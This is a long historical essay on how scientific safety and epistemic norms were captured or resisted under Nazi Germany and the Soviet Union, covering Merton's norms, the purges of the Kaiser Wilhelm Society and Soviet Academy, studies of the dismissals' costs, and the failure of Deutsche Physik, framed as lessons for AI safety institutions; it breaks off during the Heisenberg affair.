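# How scientific safety norms fared under authoritarian governments, and what this implies for AI safety institutions

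## What are scientific safety norms, and how can a government capture them?

Scientific safety norms are researchers' shared rules for keeping their work from harming people. For example, a doctor asks for consent before trying a new treatment on a patient, a microbiologist keeps dangerous bacteria in a sealed laboratory, and a chemist who causes an accident reports it. Some of these rules are written into law, but many are maintained only through training and custom. All of them depend on scientists being willing and able to apply them.

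Two twentieth-century dictatorships with large, advanced scientific communities severely strained such rules. The Nazis governed Germany under Adolf Hitler from 1933 to 1945. The Communist Party took power in Russia in 1917 and governed the Soviet Union until 1991, most brutally under Joseph Stalin, who died in 1953. What happened to the rules in those two countries is of practical importance again because governments and companies now employ people to find out whether advanced artificial intelligence (AI) systems are dangerous, and those people also need to be able to test honestly and report what they find.

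Safety norms differ from epistemic norms, which are scientists' shared rules for testing claims and deciding which to accept. For example, epistemic norms call for scientists to repeat another laboratory's experiment before relying on its result, and to judge a result without regard to who obtained it.

Most safety norms depend on epistemic norms. Suppose a laboratory grows a deadly bacterium inside a sealed cabinet and has a rule that work stops if the cabinet leaks. A technician finds a leak, but the director has already assured the ministry that the laboratory is safe, and nobody may report otherwise. Even if everyone in the laboratory sincerely believes in the rule, the bacterium escapes, because the staff cannot act on a leak they are not allowed to learn about. Consent also depends on accurate information, since a patient who agrees to a treatment after hearing a false account of its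 risks has not really agreed to it.

The dependence doesn't run the other way, though. A research team can keep flawless records of an experiment that kills its subjects.

### Merton's norms

The American sociologist Robert Merton wrote the best-known account of the rules of science, partly out of alarm about Nazi Germany. Storer, in his *Introduction* to Merton's collected papers, connects Merton's early interest in the subject with the Nazis' destruction of what they called "non-Aryan" science, meaning above all the work of Jews. In *Science and the Social Order* (1938), Merton argued that science develops persistently only in societies of a certain kind, and that belief in the value of scientific truth readily turns into doubt. He had been reading the German press, and in his notes he cited the physicist Johannes Stark, who complained in the newspaper of the SS, the Nazi elite guard, that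 three new professors had been "disciples" of non-Aryans. He also cited the Nazi educational theorist Ernst Krieck, who held that the method of science was "only a reflection of the method of government".

Merton called these rules the "ethos" of science. Scientists follow it partly because it works and partly because they have come to feel it is right. A scientist who breaks the rules feels guilty and faces colleagues' scorn, and this scorn enforces the rules more or less automatically. *The Three Merton Theses* (Enebakk, 2007) lists five elements in this first version of the ethos: impersonality, intellectual honesty, integrity, disinterestedness and organised scepticism.

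Merton thought that hostility to science also exists in liberal societies, but in a scattered form, and that dictatorship "organizes, centralizes, and hence intensifies" it (quoted in *Merton Redux*, Issues in Science and Technology, 2026). He proposed an institutional remedy, calling for "adequate defences" against changes imposed from outside the scientific community (quoted in Irwin, *Science, democracy, social (dis)order*).

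Four years later, in *The Normative Structure of Science*, Merton (1942) recast the ethos as four norms: universalism, communism, disinterestedness and organised scepticism.

Universalism means that scientists judge a claim by impersonal standards set in advance, regardless of the race, nationality, religion or class of the person who makes it. Merton's example was the Haber process, which makes ammonia from nitrogen in the air. Its inventor, Fritz Haber, came from a Jewish family, but the Nuremberg Laws, the Nazi race laws of 1935, could not stop the process from working. Universalism also means that competence alone should decide who may do research.

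Merton used "communism" to mean that scientific findings belong to everyone, not to refer to the Soviet system. Discoverers keep only the credit for their findings and have a duty to publish them. Secrecy is the opposite of this norm, which later writers usually call communalism.

In explaining the norm of disinterestedness, Merton said he thought fraud was rare in science because fellow experts could check published work, so honesty was also prudent. The term is easily misread as a claim that scientists are unselfish, but he saw no satisfactory evidence that they have better characters than other people. He warned that where qualified colleagues lose their power to check work, people begin to abuse expert authority and pseudo-science appears.

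Organised scepticism means suspending judgement until the evidence is in, whatever the subject. It brings scientists into conflict with any institution that wants uncritical respect.

All four are epistemic norms. None of them forbids scientists to hurt anybody, although the norm against secrecy comes close to requiring them to report accidents. Merton's explanation of honesty still matters a good deal for safety, because dangerous work often happens where outside colleagues cannot check it.

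Merton also noticed that governments hostile to universalism still pay lip service to it. Stark, for example, divided physics into a realistic "Aryan" kind and a dogmatic "non-Aryan" kind, which made a racial judgement look like a scientific one. In a later footnote, Merton added a 1948 attack in a Soviet journal on the idea of a "universal" science without nation or class. He replied that a nation's culture may well affect which problems its scientists choose, but not whether their answers are correct.

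### Do scientists follow these norms anywhere?

Sociologists later objected that scientists break Merton's norms in free countries too. Ian Mitroff spent three and a half years studying 42 of the most prestigious scientists who worked on the Apollo moon rocks. In *Norms and Counter-Norms in a Select Group of the Apollo Moon Scientists* (1974), he proposed that each of Merton's norms competes with an opposite norm in science, such as personal attachment with impersonal judgement, and secrecy with openness. Other sociologists who went into laboratories from the 1970s onward also found researchers devoted to their own ideas and guarded about their results.

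Merton knew of such cases. He described how German, French and English scientists in the First World War accused one another's nations of dishonesty and incompetence. He argued that these insults presupposed the norm, because national bias is only a disgrace to people who think science should be free of it. That is a fair point about what scientists believe, but it doesn't show that they act on it. Merton was also writing as an advocate. According to *Merton's 'Norms' in Political and Intellectual Context* (Turner, 2007), he was arguing with the American Left as well, and he portrayed science as already policing itself intensely and needing protection from democratic demands too.

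So it is better to compare what happens after somebody breaks a norm than to measure dictatorships against a pure science that never existed. Kojevnikov (1999), in *Dialogues about knowledge and power in totalitarian political culture*, criticises historians of Soviet science for using that ideal as their standard. A geologist who withholds his moon-rock data may lose out to a rival who has other samples, a different employer and a journal willing to print the results. If one authority controls both employers and the journal, the rival may never get the chance.

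### Ideologically correct science

Merton wrote while the Nazis were still in power. Historians have since been able to compare what several governments actually did. Gordin, Grunden and colleagues (2003), in *"Ideologically Correct" Science*, examine revolutionary France, the Soviet Union, Nazi Germany, wartime Japan, the United States in the McCarthy years and Mao's China. They use the term "ideologically correct science" for attempts by a state, or by forces within it, to make the content and institutions of science fit its ideology. The attempts often followed a pattern of four steps:

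1. The state purges scientists whom it finds unacceptable, and purges or remakes their institutions.
2. It recruits acceptable scientists.
3. It trains new scientists and founds new institutions.
4. The scientists produce the new, ideologically correct science.

Germany and the Soviet Union had very uneven success with these steps. The Nazis purged the universities almost at once, in 1933, and found plenty of competent people eager to fill the vacant posts. But they failed to train new scientists, because political demands and the Hitler Youth cut into scientific education, and then the war killed a large part of the student generation.

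The Soviet government moved more slowly. It needed the "bourgeois specialists", its name for scientists and engineers of the old order, so for most of the 1920s it paid them well and mostly left them alone while it trained replacements. The large purge came in 1928–31. By the Second World War, Communist-trained specialists worked at almost every level of research, but former bourgeois specialists outside the Party still held most senior administrative posts in the 1950s.

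The fourth step produced the two most famous cases. Deutsche Physik ("German physics") was a movement of physicists who attacked modern theoretical physics as Jewish. Lysenkoism was the doctrine of the agronomist Trofim Lysenko, who rejected genetics and won Stalin's support. Gordin and colleagues call both cases classic but atypical. Deutsche Physik failed to win control of physics in Germany, and Lysenkoism did not spread from plant breeding and genetics to the other Soviet sciences.

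They warn that if the term means a total, coordinated programme that a state deliberately carried out, it "never happened, indeed never came close". Officials disagreed with one another or lost interest, and a government that wanted weapons usually decided that it needed its physicists more than ideological purity. The four steps are best used as a checklist for judging how far a government got.

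Much of the conformity came from scientists themselves. Some chose to apply the official ideology to their work, and others described ordinary research in its language for protection. Gordin and colleagues conclude that scientists can compromise some of Merton's norms and go on doing science. A regime that abuses science may therefore still get science that works, so technical success is poor evidence of safety. German engineers, for example, tested their rockets carefully enough to make them fly, while concentration camp prisoners built those rockets under murderous conditions.

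### Four things a government can capture

Regime capture occurs when a government takes control of a scientific body's staff, money, rules or findings to make them serve its political ends. A government can control one of these without controlling the others.

A government can control scientists by deciding who holds a post and who advances. The historian Andrews, drawing on Loren Graham, notes that the Communist Party controlled higher degrees, promotions and scientific publishing. Scientists therefore had to satisfy the Party at each stage of their careers.

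A government can steer research through funding without banning any of it. Merton's notes of 1938 describe Walter Frank, who directed a new Nazi institute for the history of modern Germany. Frank professed sympathy for the study of ancient history, even that of foreign peoples, but said that the Archaeological Institute's funds would have to go to his own institute.

A scientific body's rules determine who makes decisions and how. German university faculties kept meeting and voting under the Nazis, but politically appointed deans and rectors often held almost dictatorial power. In the Soviet Union, according to Andrews, the state and its scientific institutions took the place of independent peer review, in which other experts judge research. A change to safety rules can be as small as a ministry raising the threshold at which a laboratory has to report an accident.

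The most direct kind of capture is capture of findings, in which the government decides which results scientists may publish or teach. The clearest example is the Soviet ban on genetics in 1948.

In practice, governments controlled some of these targets without controlling the others. Nazi officials who vetted a scientist's politics paid little attention to the content of his research, so they controlled people and mostly left findings alone. In the 1920s the Soviet government let able scientists of doubtful loyalty work in research institutes but wanted only politically reliable ones to teach students. A government that controls appointments may also not need censorship, because the people who would have reported an unwelcome result have left or learned to keep quiet.

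Safety findings are probably easier for a government to capture than scientific theories. Geneticists in other countries kept working regardless of what Moscow decreed, so Soviet biologists could later return to their results. By contrast, a leak inside a closed laboratory may have only a few dozen witnesses, all with the same employer.

### The two regimes and the four cases

*Totalitarianism and Science* (Holloway, 2017) defends comparing Germany under Hitler with the Soviet Union under Stalin because both sought an unprecedented degree of control over society, relied on ideology and terror, and were leaders in science. But the Nazis drove out Jewish scientists almost without regard to their expertise, whereas the Communists would tolerate a useful opponent for years. Communist ideology also reached further into science, because it included an official philosophy of nature, dialectical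 materialism, which scientists could not openly contradict.

Most of the dates for science policy in this timeline follow Gordin and colleagues, and the turn of 1932 follows Kojevnikov.

| Period | Germany | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| 1917–27 | | The Bolsheviks, later the Communist Party, take power in 1917. From 1921 they court the old specialists. |
| 1928–32 | The interior ministry issues guidelines on human experiments in 1931. | The Shakhty trial of engineers in 1928 opens an attack on the specialists. A new bargain with them takes shape from 1932. |
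| 1933–38 | Hitler takes power and purges the universities in 1933. Rearmament brings scientists new opportunities, especially from 1936. The Prussian Academy of Sciences asks its last Jewish member to resign in 1938. | Lysenko links his theories to Marxism and gains Stalin's praise. |
| 1939–45 | Doctors experiment on concentration camp prisoners. Germany surrenders in 1945. | The geneticist Nikolai Vavilov, Lysenko's leading opponent, dies in prison. |
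| 1946–65 | American judges at Nuremberg try doctors for the experiments in 1946–47. | Lysenko's speech of 1948 brings the ban on genetics. Stalin dies in 1953. Genetics returns in 1965, after the fall of Nikita Khrushchev, his successor. |
| 1979–91 | | Anthrax leaks from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk in 1979. The Soviet Union dissolves in 1991. |

Deutsche Physik and Lysenkoism tested epistemic norms. In both, a group with political backing wanted ideology to help settle a scientific question, and the outcome depended on whether other scientists could keep applying their usual standards. Lysenkoism also did harm outside science, because the government based farming practices on it.

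The other two cases tested safety norms directly. German doctors who experimented on prisoners knew about the danger, and in many experiments they were studying the danger itself. The failure was in protecting the prisoners. Soviet biosafety, the containment of dangerous microbes, is closest to the example of the leaking cabinet. It involved both rules for handling microbes and the freedom to report a failure, and a laboratory could have the rules without that freedom.

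## How did governments take control of scientific bodies?

The Nazi and Soviet governments both began by changing who worked in scientific institutions, but the Nazis mainly removed people while the Soviet leadership mainly added them. *Purges in Comparative Perspective* (Beyler, Kojevnikov and Wang, 2005) examines these changes in each country's leading scientific organisation. These were the Kaiser Wilhelm Society, a network of German research institutes that later became the Max Planck Society, and the Soviet Academy of Sciences. In both organisations, the scientists and administrators in charge themselves carried out much of what the government wanted, hoping to keep control of whatever they cared about most.

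### Germany: removing people

On 7 April 1933, a little over two months after Hitler took power, his government issued the Law for the Restoration of the Professional Civil Service (the Civil Service Law). Despite its name, its purpose was to expel people from the civil service. The third paragraph ordered the retirement of civil servants "not of Aryan descent", which included anyone with even one Jewish grandparent. The fourth allowed the government to dismiss those whose past politics cast doubt on their loyalty, mainly Communists and Social Democrats.

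The law exempted "non-Aryans" who had held their posts since August 1914, had fought at the front in the First World War, or had lost a father or son in it. The Nuremberg Laws of 1935 ended these exemptions. Most German professors were civil servants, and further decrees extended the law to university staff who were not. *Quality Matters* (Waldinger, 2010) cites an early count of 1,111 dismissals from the universities in 1933 and 1934, about 15 per cent of their researchers.

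The Kaiser Wilhelm Society had more room for manoeuvre than a university. Some of its institutes were funded mainly by industry and private endowments, and these could avoid the law altogether. The society's head office soon had a routine for the rest. Each employee filled in a questionnaire about ancestry and political affiliations and gave it to the institute's director, who sent it to head office, which reported to the ministries. Friedrich Glum, the society's general director, wanted complete paperwork even from institutes with nobody to dismiss. He told one director that it would be useful to have proof that at least one institute had employed no "non-Aryans".

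Administrators ended contracts on exactly the date the law required and paid exactly the severance due. In a few cases, local branches of the Nazi labour organisation appealed against a dismissal and portrayed the society as the agent of a distant central government.

Beyler and colleagues call this pattern self-coordination, meaning that an institution carries out a new regime's demands itself, often to keep some control over how it does so. By March 1934 the society had dismissed at least 59 of the 767 staff at its mainly state-funded institutes, or about 8 per cent. Of these, 45 were dismissed as "non-Aryans" and at least 14 as political opponents. The figure leaves out those who resigned under pressure, and a later estimate puts the number affected at around 100.

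The society's president was Max Planck, the founder of quantum theory. He and Glum were on holiday in Italy when the law appeared. Moves against Jewish staff had started a day earlier at the society's medical research institute in Heidelberg. Head office complained to the Prussian Education Ministry about the procedure, saying that such things ought to happen through a central decree and not "spontaneously and locally". Ernst Telschow, one of the assistants left in charge in Berlin, wrote to Planck and Glum that they need not cut their holidays short. Planck came back in early May.

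The society's traditions help explain why its leaders found forced dismissals easier to accept than forced appointments. Under the Harnack Principle, named after its first president, the society chose the best researcher to direct an institute and let him run it as he saw fit. A director imposed from outside would have destroyed that arrangement, while a forced dismissal left it intact, at least formally.

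So the leaders interceded mostly for directors, such as the cell physiologist Otto Warburg, and for people with a personal claim on them. Fanny Du Bois-Reymond, a gardener at the plant-breeding institute and the granddaughter of a famous physiologist, had such a claim. She had one Jewish grandmother. After she appealed to Planck, Glum discovered that the grandmother had been baptised, which seemed to exempt Du Bois-Reymond. The Interior Ministry's expert on racial questions replied that the baptism did not count because it had not taken place in infancy, and Du Bois-Reymond lost her job.

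Planck fought harder when Nazi employees tried to gain a say in running the society. In June 1933 their organisation in Dahlem, the Berlin district with the most institutes, claimed the right to appoint two members of the society's Senate. Planck protested, and the Interior Ministry backed him. In September the same activists called the directors to a meeting at a few hours' notice and denounced two of them, Reginald Herzog and the biochemist Carl Neuberg. Both eventually had to leave, Neuberg in 1935, although officials had discounted the specific charges against him.

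Head office responded by ordering staff to take complaints to their director or the president, and never to an outside body. This gave directors some protection from informers in 1933. The order would also have stopped a technician from telling an outside inspector about a dangerous laboratory.

### The fight over Haber's institute

Fritz Haber directed the society's Institute for Physical Chemistry and Electrochemistry. He had helped lead the development of Germany's chemical weapons in the First World War. His war service exempted him from the new law, but his staff had no such protection.

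Early on, Haber proposed that the society ask for a "steward" to guide the dismissals before the government presented it with a finished plan. Telschow refused because he thought this would hand authority to a "state commissar". An Education Ministry official then hinted that the ministry might keep some leading Jewish scholars on strict conditions. Haber would have to dismiss his Jewish subordinates immediately. He arranged for many of them to leave. He then resigned, explaining that he was unwilling to change his standards for choosing colleagues, and died in exile the following year.

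The society's administrators thought his attitude gravely endangered the institute, and events seemed to prove them right. The Education and Defence Ministries appointed the chemist Gerhart Jander as acting director without consulting the society. The military wanted to use the institute for chemical weapons research.

Planck didn't object to the weapons. He assured the ministries that the society would put itself "in the service of national defense", but he insisted that Jander's appointment could only be provisional. He told the Interior Ministry that the society had always followed the "leadership principle", the Nazi term for giving one man complete authority, and that Jander's appointment had broken the chain of command. He argued that if the military wanted to direct the institute, it should pay more of the bills, or else the government should help the society expand elsewhere, for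 instance in physics.

The Interior Ministry, annoyed that nobody had consulted it either, took the society's side. After months of bargaining, the ministries agreed that Jander would stay only until the society found somebody better, and the Defence Ministry stopped insisting on him as long as the work it wanted went ahead. In 1935 the directorship went to Peter Adolf Thiessen, a competent chemist who was also an "old fighter", an early member of the Nazi movement. He was not Planck's first choice, but he had come through the society's usual channels. German scientists were still most willing to fight over senior posts, as in the later campaign against the physicist Werner Heisenberg.

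Planck had saved the society's procedure. The government got a loyal Nazi as director all the same, and the military got its research.

Beyler and colleagues write that "preserving the freedom of science meant purging scientists." By the usual measures, the society did well in these years. Its budget almost doubled between 1933 and 1940, and it opened sixteen new institutes or research stations between 1933 and 1943. During the war, its plant breeders benefited when German researchers seized institutes in occupied countries.

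### The Soviet Union: adding people

In the late 1920s the Academy of Sciences had about forty full members, who held their seats for life and elected their own successors. Almost all were bourgeois specialists from before the revolution. The government had accepted their professional cooperation, but from 1928 it demanded active supporters.

Some radicals wanted to close the Academy. The government instead enlarged it through a new statute that nearly doubled the number of full members, to 85. Unlike a purge, this let the government change the Academy's character while leaving nearly all the famous members in place.

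It also changed how candidates were nominated. By custom, the Academy's own commissions put forward one name for each vacancy. This time the commissions also included junior researchers and delegates from trade unions and political organisations, and newspapers scrutinised the candidates. The physiologist Ivan Pavlov protested, but most of his colleagues gave way, hoping to balance scholarship against politics in the final list. Of the 42 candidates, eight were Marxist scholars or Party members.

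On 12 January 1929 the academicians voted down three of the candidates, all Communists. Newspapers and officials attacked the Academy so fiercely that its frightened leaders asked for a second ballot, which its statute did not permit. All three men then won. Levin's *Expedient Catastrophe* (1988) cites newspaper reports of a vote of 28 to 9, apparently on the plan to hold the second ballot. One academician, who evidently did not want to be listed as an opponent, told reporters that he had voted in favour and had been put on the list of opponents by mistake.

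The pressure on the Academy continued after the election. In February several academicians, including its permanent secretary, Sergei Oldenburg, publicly promised their full cooperation with "Soviet public organs" in examining the Academy's affairs. Levin reads this as an offer to inform on colleagues. That summer a commission under the trade union official Yuri Figatner, which included several of the Academy's own people, searched the staff for former nobles and tsarist officers. It dismissed 128 full-time employees, about 11 per cent, and more than 500 affiliated ones. Most were librarians, administrators and ordinary researchers. The commission found willing helpers among middle-ranking scientists, to whom it held out the prospect of more rights for the "underprivileged", but they never received these rights.

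In October the commission found politically sensitive papers in the Academy's library, including the original of the last tsar's abdication and files of his secret police. The authorities declared they had uncovered a monarchist conspiracy, although Figatner himself admitted the Academy had told the government about some of these papers in 1926. Four full members, all historians, went into exile for five years.

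In February 1931 the remaining academicians met to consider expelling them. The president, Alexander Karpinsky, protested that the government had imposed the rule they were acting under. The new permanent secretary, a Party member, declared the vote unanimous because nobody had raised a hand against expulsion.

The academicians also received rewards. The Academy's budget rose 41 per cent in 1929–30, the year that began in the middle of the purge. Full members' pay rose from 250 to 325 roubles a month, and junior staff's from 50 to 75.

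The nomenklatura, a system of approved appointments, made this kind of control routine throughout Soviet life. Communist Party committees kept lists of important posts, and nobody could take up or leave a listed post without the committee's approval. The historian Moshe Lewin (2003) notes in *Rebuilding the Soviet Nomenklatura 1945-1948* that scholars use the word for both the Party's staffing procedures and the officials chosen through them.

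Party officials decided senior appointments beforehand, though academicians could still nominate and vote as the Academy's statute prescribed. Anyone who read only the statute would have thought the Academy governed itself.

During the 1930s the Soviet Academy of Sciences in effect became the country's ministry of science, appointing institute directors and distributing research money. Under Stalin the staff of its institutes grew from about 1,000 to more than 10,000. The president was usually still a non-Party scholar, with a Communist as permanent secretary or vice-president. Many institutes similarly paired an experienced specialist with a younger, politically reliable colleague.

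Party membership did not protect scientists. In the Great Terror of 1936–38 the government arrested ten full members of the Academy, more than in any other period, and most of them were Communists. Pulkovo Observatory lost most of its leading astronomers. According to Beyler and colleagues, quarrels inside an institute were especially dangerous because they turned into political accusations that usually ruined both sides. So even a scientist with a sound complaint about a colleague's work had a strong reason to keep quiet.

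After the Second World War, personnel officers in the institutes could grant or refuse security clearances. They used this power to limit the number of Jewish scientists, under a policy the government never announced. Many scientists learned of the policy only when an administrator mentioned it in conversation.

### What the dismissals cost

Economists have treated the German dismissals as a natural experiment. The Nazis dismissed people for their ancestry or politics, so some university departments lost half their professors while others lost none, for reasons unrelated to how each department would otherwise have developed. Researchers can therefore compare the two groups before and after 1933.

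Waldinger studied the 690 people who took doctorates in mathematics at German universities between 1923 and 1938. Of the 224 mathematics professors in post at the start of 1933, 41 lost their positions within two years. Göttingen lost 10 out of 17 and Berlin 5 out of 13. When the Nazi education minister asked the Göttingen mathematician David Hilbert how mathematics was faring there without Jewish influence, Hilbert reportedly answered that there was really none left. The dismissed professors were younger than those who stayed and much more productive. They made up 18 per cent of the total but accounted for 47 per cent of publications, weighted by citations.

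Waldinger measured a department's quality by averaging the citations to papers its professors had published between 1925 and 1932, so the measure changes only when professors arrive or leave. He then estimated how students' later careers changed when dismissals altered their department's quality, controlling for lasting differences between departments and for anything that affected all of a year's students equally. The table shows the effect of raising faculty quality by one standard deviation. A fall of the same size would have the opposite effect.

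| Outcome for the student | Average for all students | Effect of better faculty |
|---|---|---|
| Published the dissertation in a top journal | 24% | +13 percentage points |
| Later became a full professor | 19% | +10 percentage points |
| Other researchers ever cited the student's work | 30% | +16 percentage points |
| Number of lifetime citations | 11.2 | +6.3 |

These effects are large, but the colleagues who stayed behind seem to have published about as much as before. In *Peer effects in science*, Waldinger (2012) followed physicists, chemists and mathematicians at German universities from 1925 to 1938. He found no evidence that scientists published less after losing colleagues in their own department, even outstanding ones.

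The departments recovered less easily. Waldinger (2016), in *Bombs, brains, and science*, compared the effects of the dismissals with those of the wartime bombing of university buildings. Losing 10 per cent of a department's human capital, meaning its scientists and their abilities, lowered its output by 0.2 standard deviations, and output remained lower in the long run. Losing 10 per cent of its physical capital lowered output by only 0.05 standard deviations, and that drop did not last.

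The findings are compatible. A department lost the work of the people it had dismissed and trained its students less well. *German Jewish Émigrés and U.S. Invention* (Moser, Voena and Waldinger, 2013) reports from this research that it also later hired weaker scientists. The output of the professors who remained changed very little, so anyone who judged the purge by that output would have missed most of the damage.

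Moser and her co-authors identified 26 chemists dismissed from German and Austrian universities who went on to work in the United States. They compared 60 classes of US patents in which these émigrés were active with 106 classes in which other German chemists, but none of the émigrés, held patents. After 1933, patenting by US inventors rose by 31 per cent in the émigrés' classes relative to the others.

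The émigrés might have moved into fields that were about to boom, so the economists predicted the émigrés' fields from the work dismissed chemists had been doing before 1933, which they had not chosen with American prospects in mind. The estimate then rose to 71 per cent. It shrinks when the economists allow for earlier trends in each class, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size. Most of the increase came from inventors new to these fields, while established inventors did not become more productive.

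American employers could have gained more from scientists who had been forced out of their posts. For example, the chemical company Du Pont turned away Carl Neuberg, a biochemist forced out of the Kaiser Wilhelm Society, because he "looked" too Jewish.

None of these studies measured safety. But a laboratory also relies on training and recruitment to supply people who can recognise hazards, so a purge could weaken its safety in the same slow way, without suddenly changing the work of those who remain.

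### Did compliance save the institutions?

After 1945 the Allies investigated Germans in responsible posts for their Nazi past, and scientists wrote testimonials for one another. Germans nicknamed these letters *Persilscheine*, after a brand of laundry detergent. Adolf Butenandt, Neuberg's successor at the biochemistry institute, wrote one for Telschow, who had become the society's general director in 1937. Butenandt wrote that Telschow had kept research free from Party influence and had insisted on choosing directors on purely scientific grounds. Another director wrote that Telschow had joined the Nazi Party in 1933 only because his office wanted him to. Spokesmen for the new Max Planck Society took pride in having kept control of appointments, unlike their Soviet counterparts.

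This defence is partly right. The society survived with most of its procedures intact, and it got rid of Jander. Haber's resignation also created the vacancy that the ministries filled. But the military wanted his institute whoever ran it, and his legal exemption would have run out in 1935. By staying, he might have gained two years, but he would have had to dismiss his own staff.

The society's leaders probably had more bargaining power than they used. Ministries were competing with one another, the Interior Ministry twice took its side, and at least one official was willing to discuss exceptions for eminent Jewish scholars. Planck put months of effort and a good deal of his influence into a single directorship but made no comparable stand for the 59. It is hard to say whether one would have worked, since most of the society's quiet attempts to get round the law failed.

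Beyler and colleagues found that none of the organisations they studied considered withdrawing from its partnership with the government. These included the US National Academy of Sciences, which worked in the far milder conditions of the early Cold War. The claim that refusal would have destroyed the institution was therefore never tested and rests on its leaders' word.

Historians disagree about how real the threat to the Soviet Academy was. Loren Graham argued that the government might have abolished it if its members had rejected all eight Party candidates in 1929. Levin disagrees, arguing that the Academy still had a special status and that its existing structure was too useful for a centralising state to discard. If he is right, the second ballot did little to save the Academy, but it may still have protected the men who voted, since the government could arrest an academician much more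 easily than it could replace the Academy.

Usefulness also seems to explain much of the freedom that universities kept. The case studies in *Universities Under Dictatorship* (Connelly and Grüttner, 2005) show that universities protected more of their freedom in the natural sciences than in the social sciences, and more in research than in teaching. When professors at Leningrad State University fought to keep advanced research in 1932, they argued that it helped train specialists and serve industry, rather than appealing to academic freedom. Individual scientists could benefit from the same reasoning. In 1937 the physicist Pyotr Kapitza wrote to Stalin on behalf of an arrested colleague, the theorist Vladimir Fock, and the authorities promptly released Fock.

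An appeal to usefulness works best for research that the government already wants. It is much less effective for a safety rule that would slow that research, and it did not help a gardener at the plant-breeding institute.

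## Why did Deutsche Physik fail to take over physics?

Two Nobel laureates led Deutsche Physik, and many scientists took their early success under Hitler as proof that the Nazis meant to remake science. The movement failed mainly because its leaders quarrelled with more powerful Nazis, while their opponents won support from officials and agencies that could protect and fund them. The opponents won this support by arguing that Germany needed modern physics. They kept their theories and their control of the profession, and became more deeply involved in the government's work.

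### What Lenard and Stark taught

Philipp Lenard won the Nobel Prize in 1905 for his experiments on cathode rays, streams of electrons in a vacuum tube. He was then the most respected physicist in Germany, according to Physik Journal (2012). Johannes Stark won the prize in 1919, partly for discovering that an electric field splits the lines in the spectrum of light from atoms. Stark later opposed relativity, but in 1907, as the editor of a yearbook, he asked the little-known Albert Einstein to write a review of it.

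In Einstein's special theory of relativity, measured lengths and times depend on the observer's motion. The theory also did away with the ether, the invisible medium that physicists had thought carried light waves. His general theory explained gravity as a curvature of space and time. Quantum mechanics, developed in the 1920s, often predicts only the probability that an atom will do something, without giving a picture of how it happens.

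Lenard, Stark and their allies wanted physics to have definite causes and mechanisms that people could visualise, and they ranked experiment above theory. *Between Pacifism and Nuclear Energy (1930-1955)* (2007) recounts their arguments that relativity had no conclusive experimental support and that classical physics could produce the same results. These were scientific objections, and Einstein tried to answer them. But *General relativity and the growth of a sub-discipline "gravitation"* (2016) says Lenard's criticism then became "pure resistance, colored by nationalism, and later anti-semitism". In 1924, while Hitler was in prison for a failed coup, Lenard and Stark publicly declared their support for him.

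Supporters of Deutsche Physik also developed a racial theory of science. In *Respect for Facts and Aptitude for Exact Observation*, Stark (1934) claimed that Germans observe nature as it is, whereas Jews start from their own opinions, turn to theory and suppress inconvenient facts. He thought science was as national as art. Heinrich Hertz, who discovered radio waves, was an obvious counterexample because his father's family was of Jewish descent. Stark replied that Hertz had a German mother, who might have passed on her gifts. He also said that Jews could achieve a good deal by imitating Germans. These two excuses meant that no discovery by a Jewish physicist could count against the theory.

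In his *Foreword to "German physics"*, Lenard (1935) likewise wrote that science is "determined by race or by blood". The foreword introduced a four-volume textbook that went through many printings up to 1944. In the first volume of *German Physics*, Lenard (1936) complained of an "all-corrupting foreign spirit permeating physics and mathematics". Yet he also insisted that the laws of nature are real and hold regardless of what anybody thinks. He therefore believed that some races were better at finding the truth, not that each race had its own true physics. This made the doctrine largely a claim about who should have authority. Stark drew the practical conclusion that only "nationally-conscious German men" should hold leading scientific posts.

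Professional grievance probably played a part. Walker's chapter *Compromising with Hitler* (2024) describes Lenard and Stark as physicists who could not follow Einstein's work, and *Werner Heisenberg (1901-1976)* calls them "overjealous". But jealousy can't be the whole explanation, since other experimenters who had little use for the new theories sided with the theorists. Lenard and Stark found in antisemitism both an explanation for why the profession had moved on without them and a way to reverse that.

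### Stark's bid for control

When Hitler took power, Stark offered his own and Lenard's advice to the new interior minister, Wilhelm Frick, whom he knew personally. *The German Physical Society Under National Socialism* (Hoffmann and Walker, 2004) quotes his letter telling Lenard that the time had come to make "our conception of science and research count". Lenard, who had already retired, received mostly honours. Stark became president of the Reich Physical and Technical Institute, the national laboratory for measurement standards and one of the country's best-equipped physics centres. He also became president of the German Research Foundation, the main source of research grants.

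Stark also wanted to control university appointments, the physics journals and the German Physical Society. Other leading Nazis, such as Joseph Goebbels in propaganda, were building similar empires. The historian Mark Walker, in *The German Physical Society under National Socialism in Context*, thinks Stark could have changed what sort of physics Germans did if he had controlled both publications and grants.

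Stark announced his plans at the society's meeting in Würzburg in September 1933, saying that his institute would become the "central executive body" of German physics. Max von Laue, a Nobel laureate and friend of Einstein's, had spoken before him about the Catholic Church's persecution of Galileo, and his listeners understood that he was talking about Einstein. The members passed over Stark and chose Karl Mey, the head of research at the lighting company Osram, as their next president. Mey's job in industry made him less dependent on the ministries than a professor was, but he still filled his conference speeches with praise for Hitler.

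Laue later blocked Stark's election to the Prussian Academy of Sciences too. Stark could only retaliate by forbidding his institute's staff to hold office in the society. Nobody disciplined Laue for either act.

The editors therefore kept control of their journals, and most of them kept politics out. German physicists kept publishing on relativity and citing Einstein and other émigrés. Supporters of Deutsche Physik had their own journal for ideological attacks, but the professional journals accepted only physics from them, and that physics was usually old-fashioned. In February 1936, Laue praised Lenard's personality and love of nature but wrote that his book "cannot exactly be a modern textbook of physics" (von Laue, in *Review of Philipp Lenard's "German physics"*).

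Stark soon lost what he had gained. He fought with officials in the education ministry and the Party, and in 1936 they forced him out of the Research Foundation and took away his control of his institute's budget. He retired from the institute in 1939. His successors in both posts mainly funded applied and often military research, and some basic research. Walker notes that Stark had done much the same, except that he had stopped supporting modern physics.

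### The Munich succession and the Heisenberg affair

Stark could still do harm through the press. Arnold Sommerfeld, who had made Munich a leading centre of theoretical physics, was due to retire, and he and his colleagues wanted Werner Heisenberg to succeed him. Heisenberg, a founder of quantum mechanics and a Nobel laureate, was not Jewish, but he taught relativity and defended it in public.

In January 1936 the Party's newspaper, the *Völkischer Beobachter*, printed *German physics and Jewish physics*, in which Menzel, a physics student, attacked modern theory. Heisenberg wrote a reply, which the newspaper printed with a rejoinder from Stark. Stark demanded that Heisenberg's kind of physics no longer have a decisive influence on who became a professor. Heisenberg then took the dispute to the education ministry, with the support of well-known experimental physicists.

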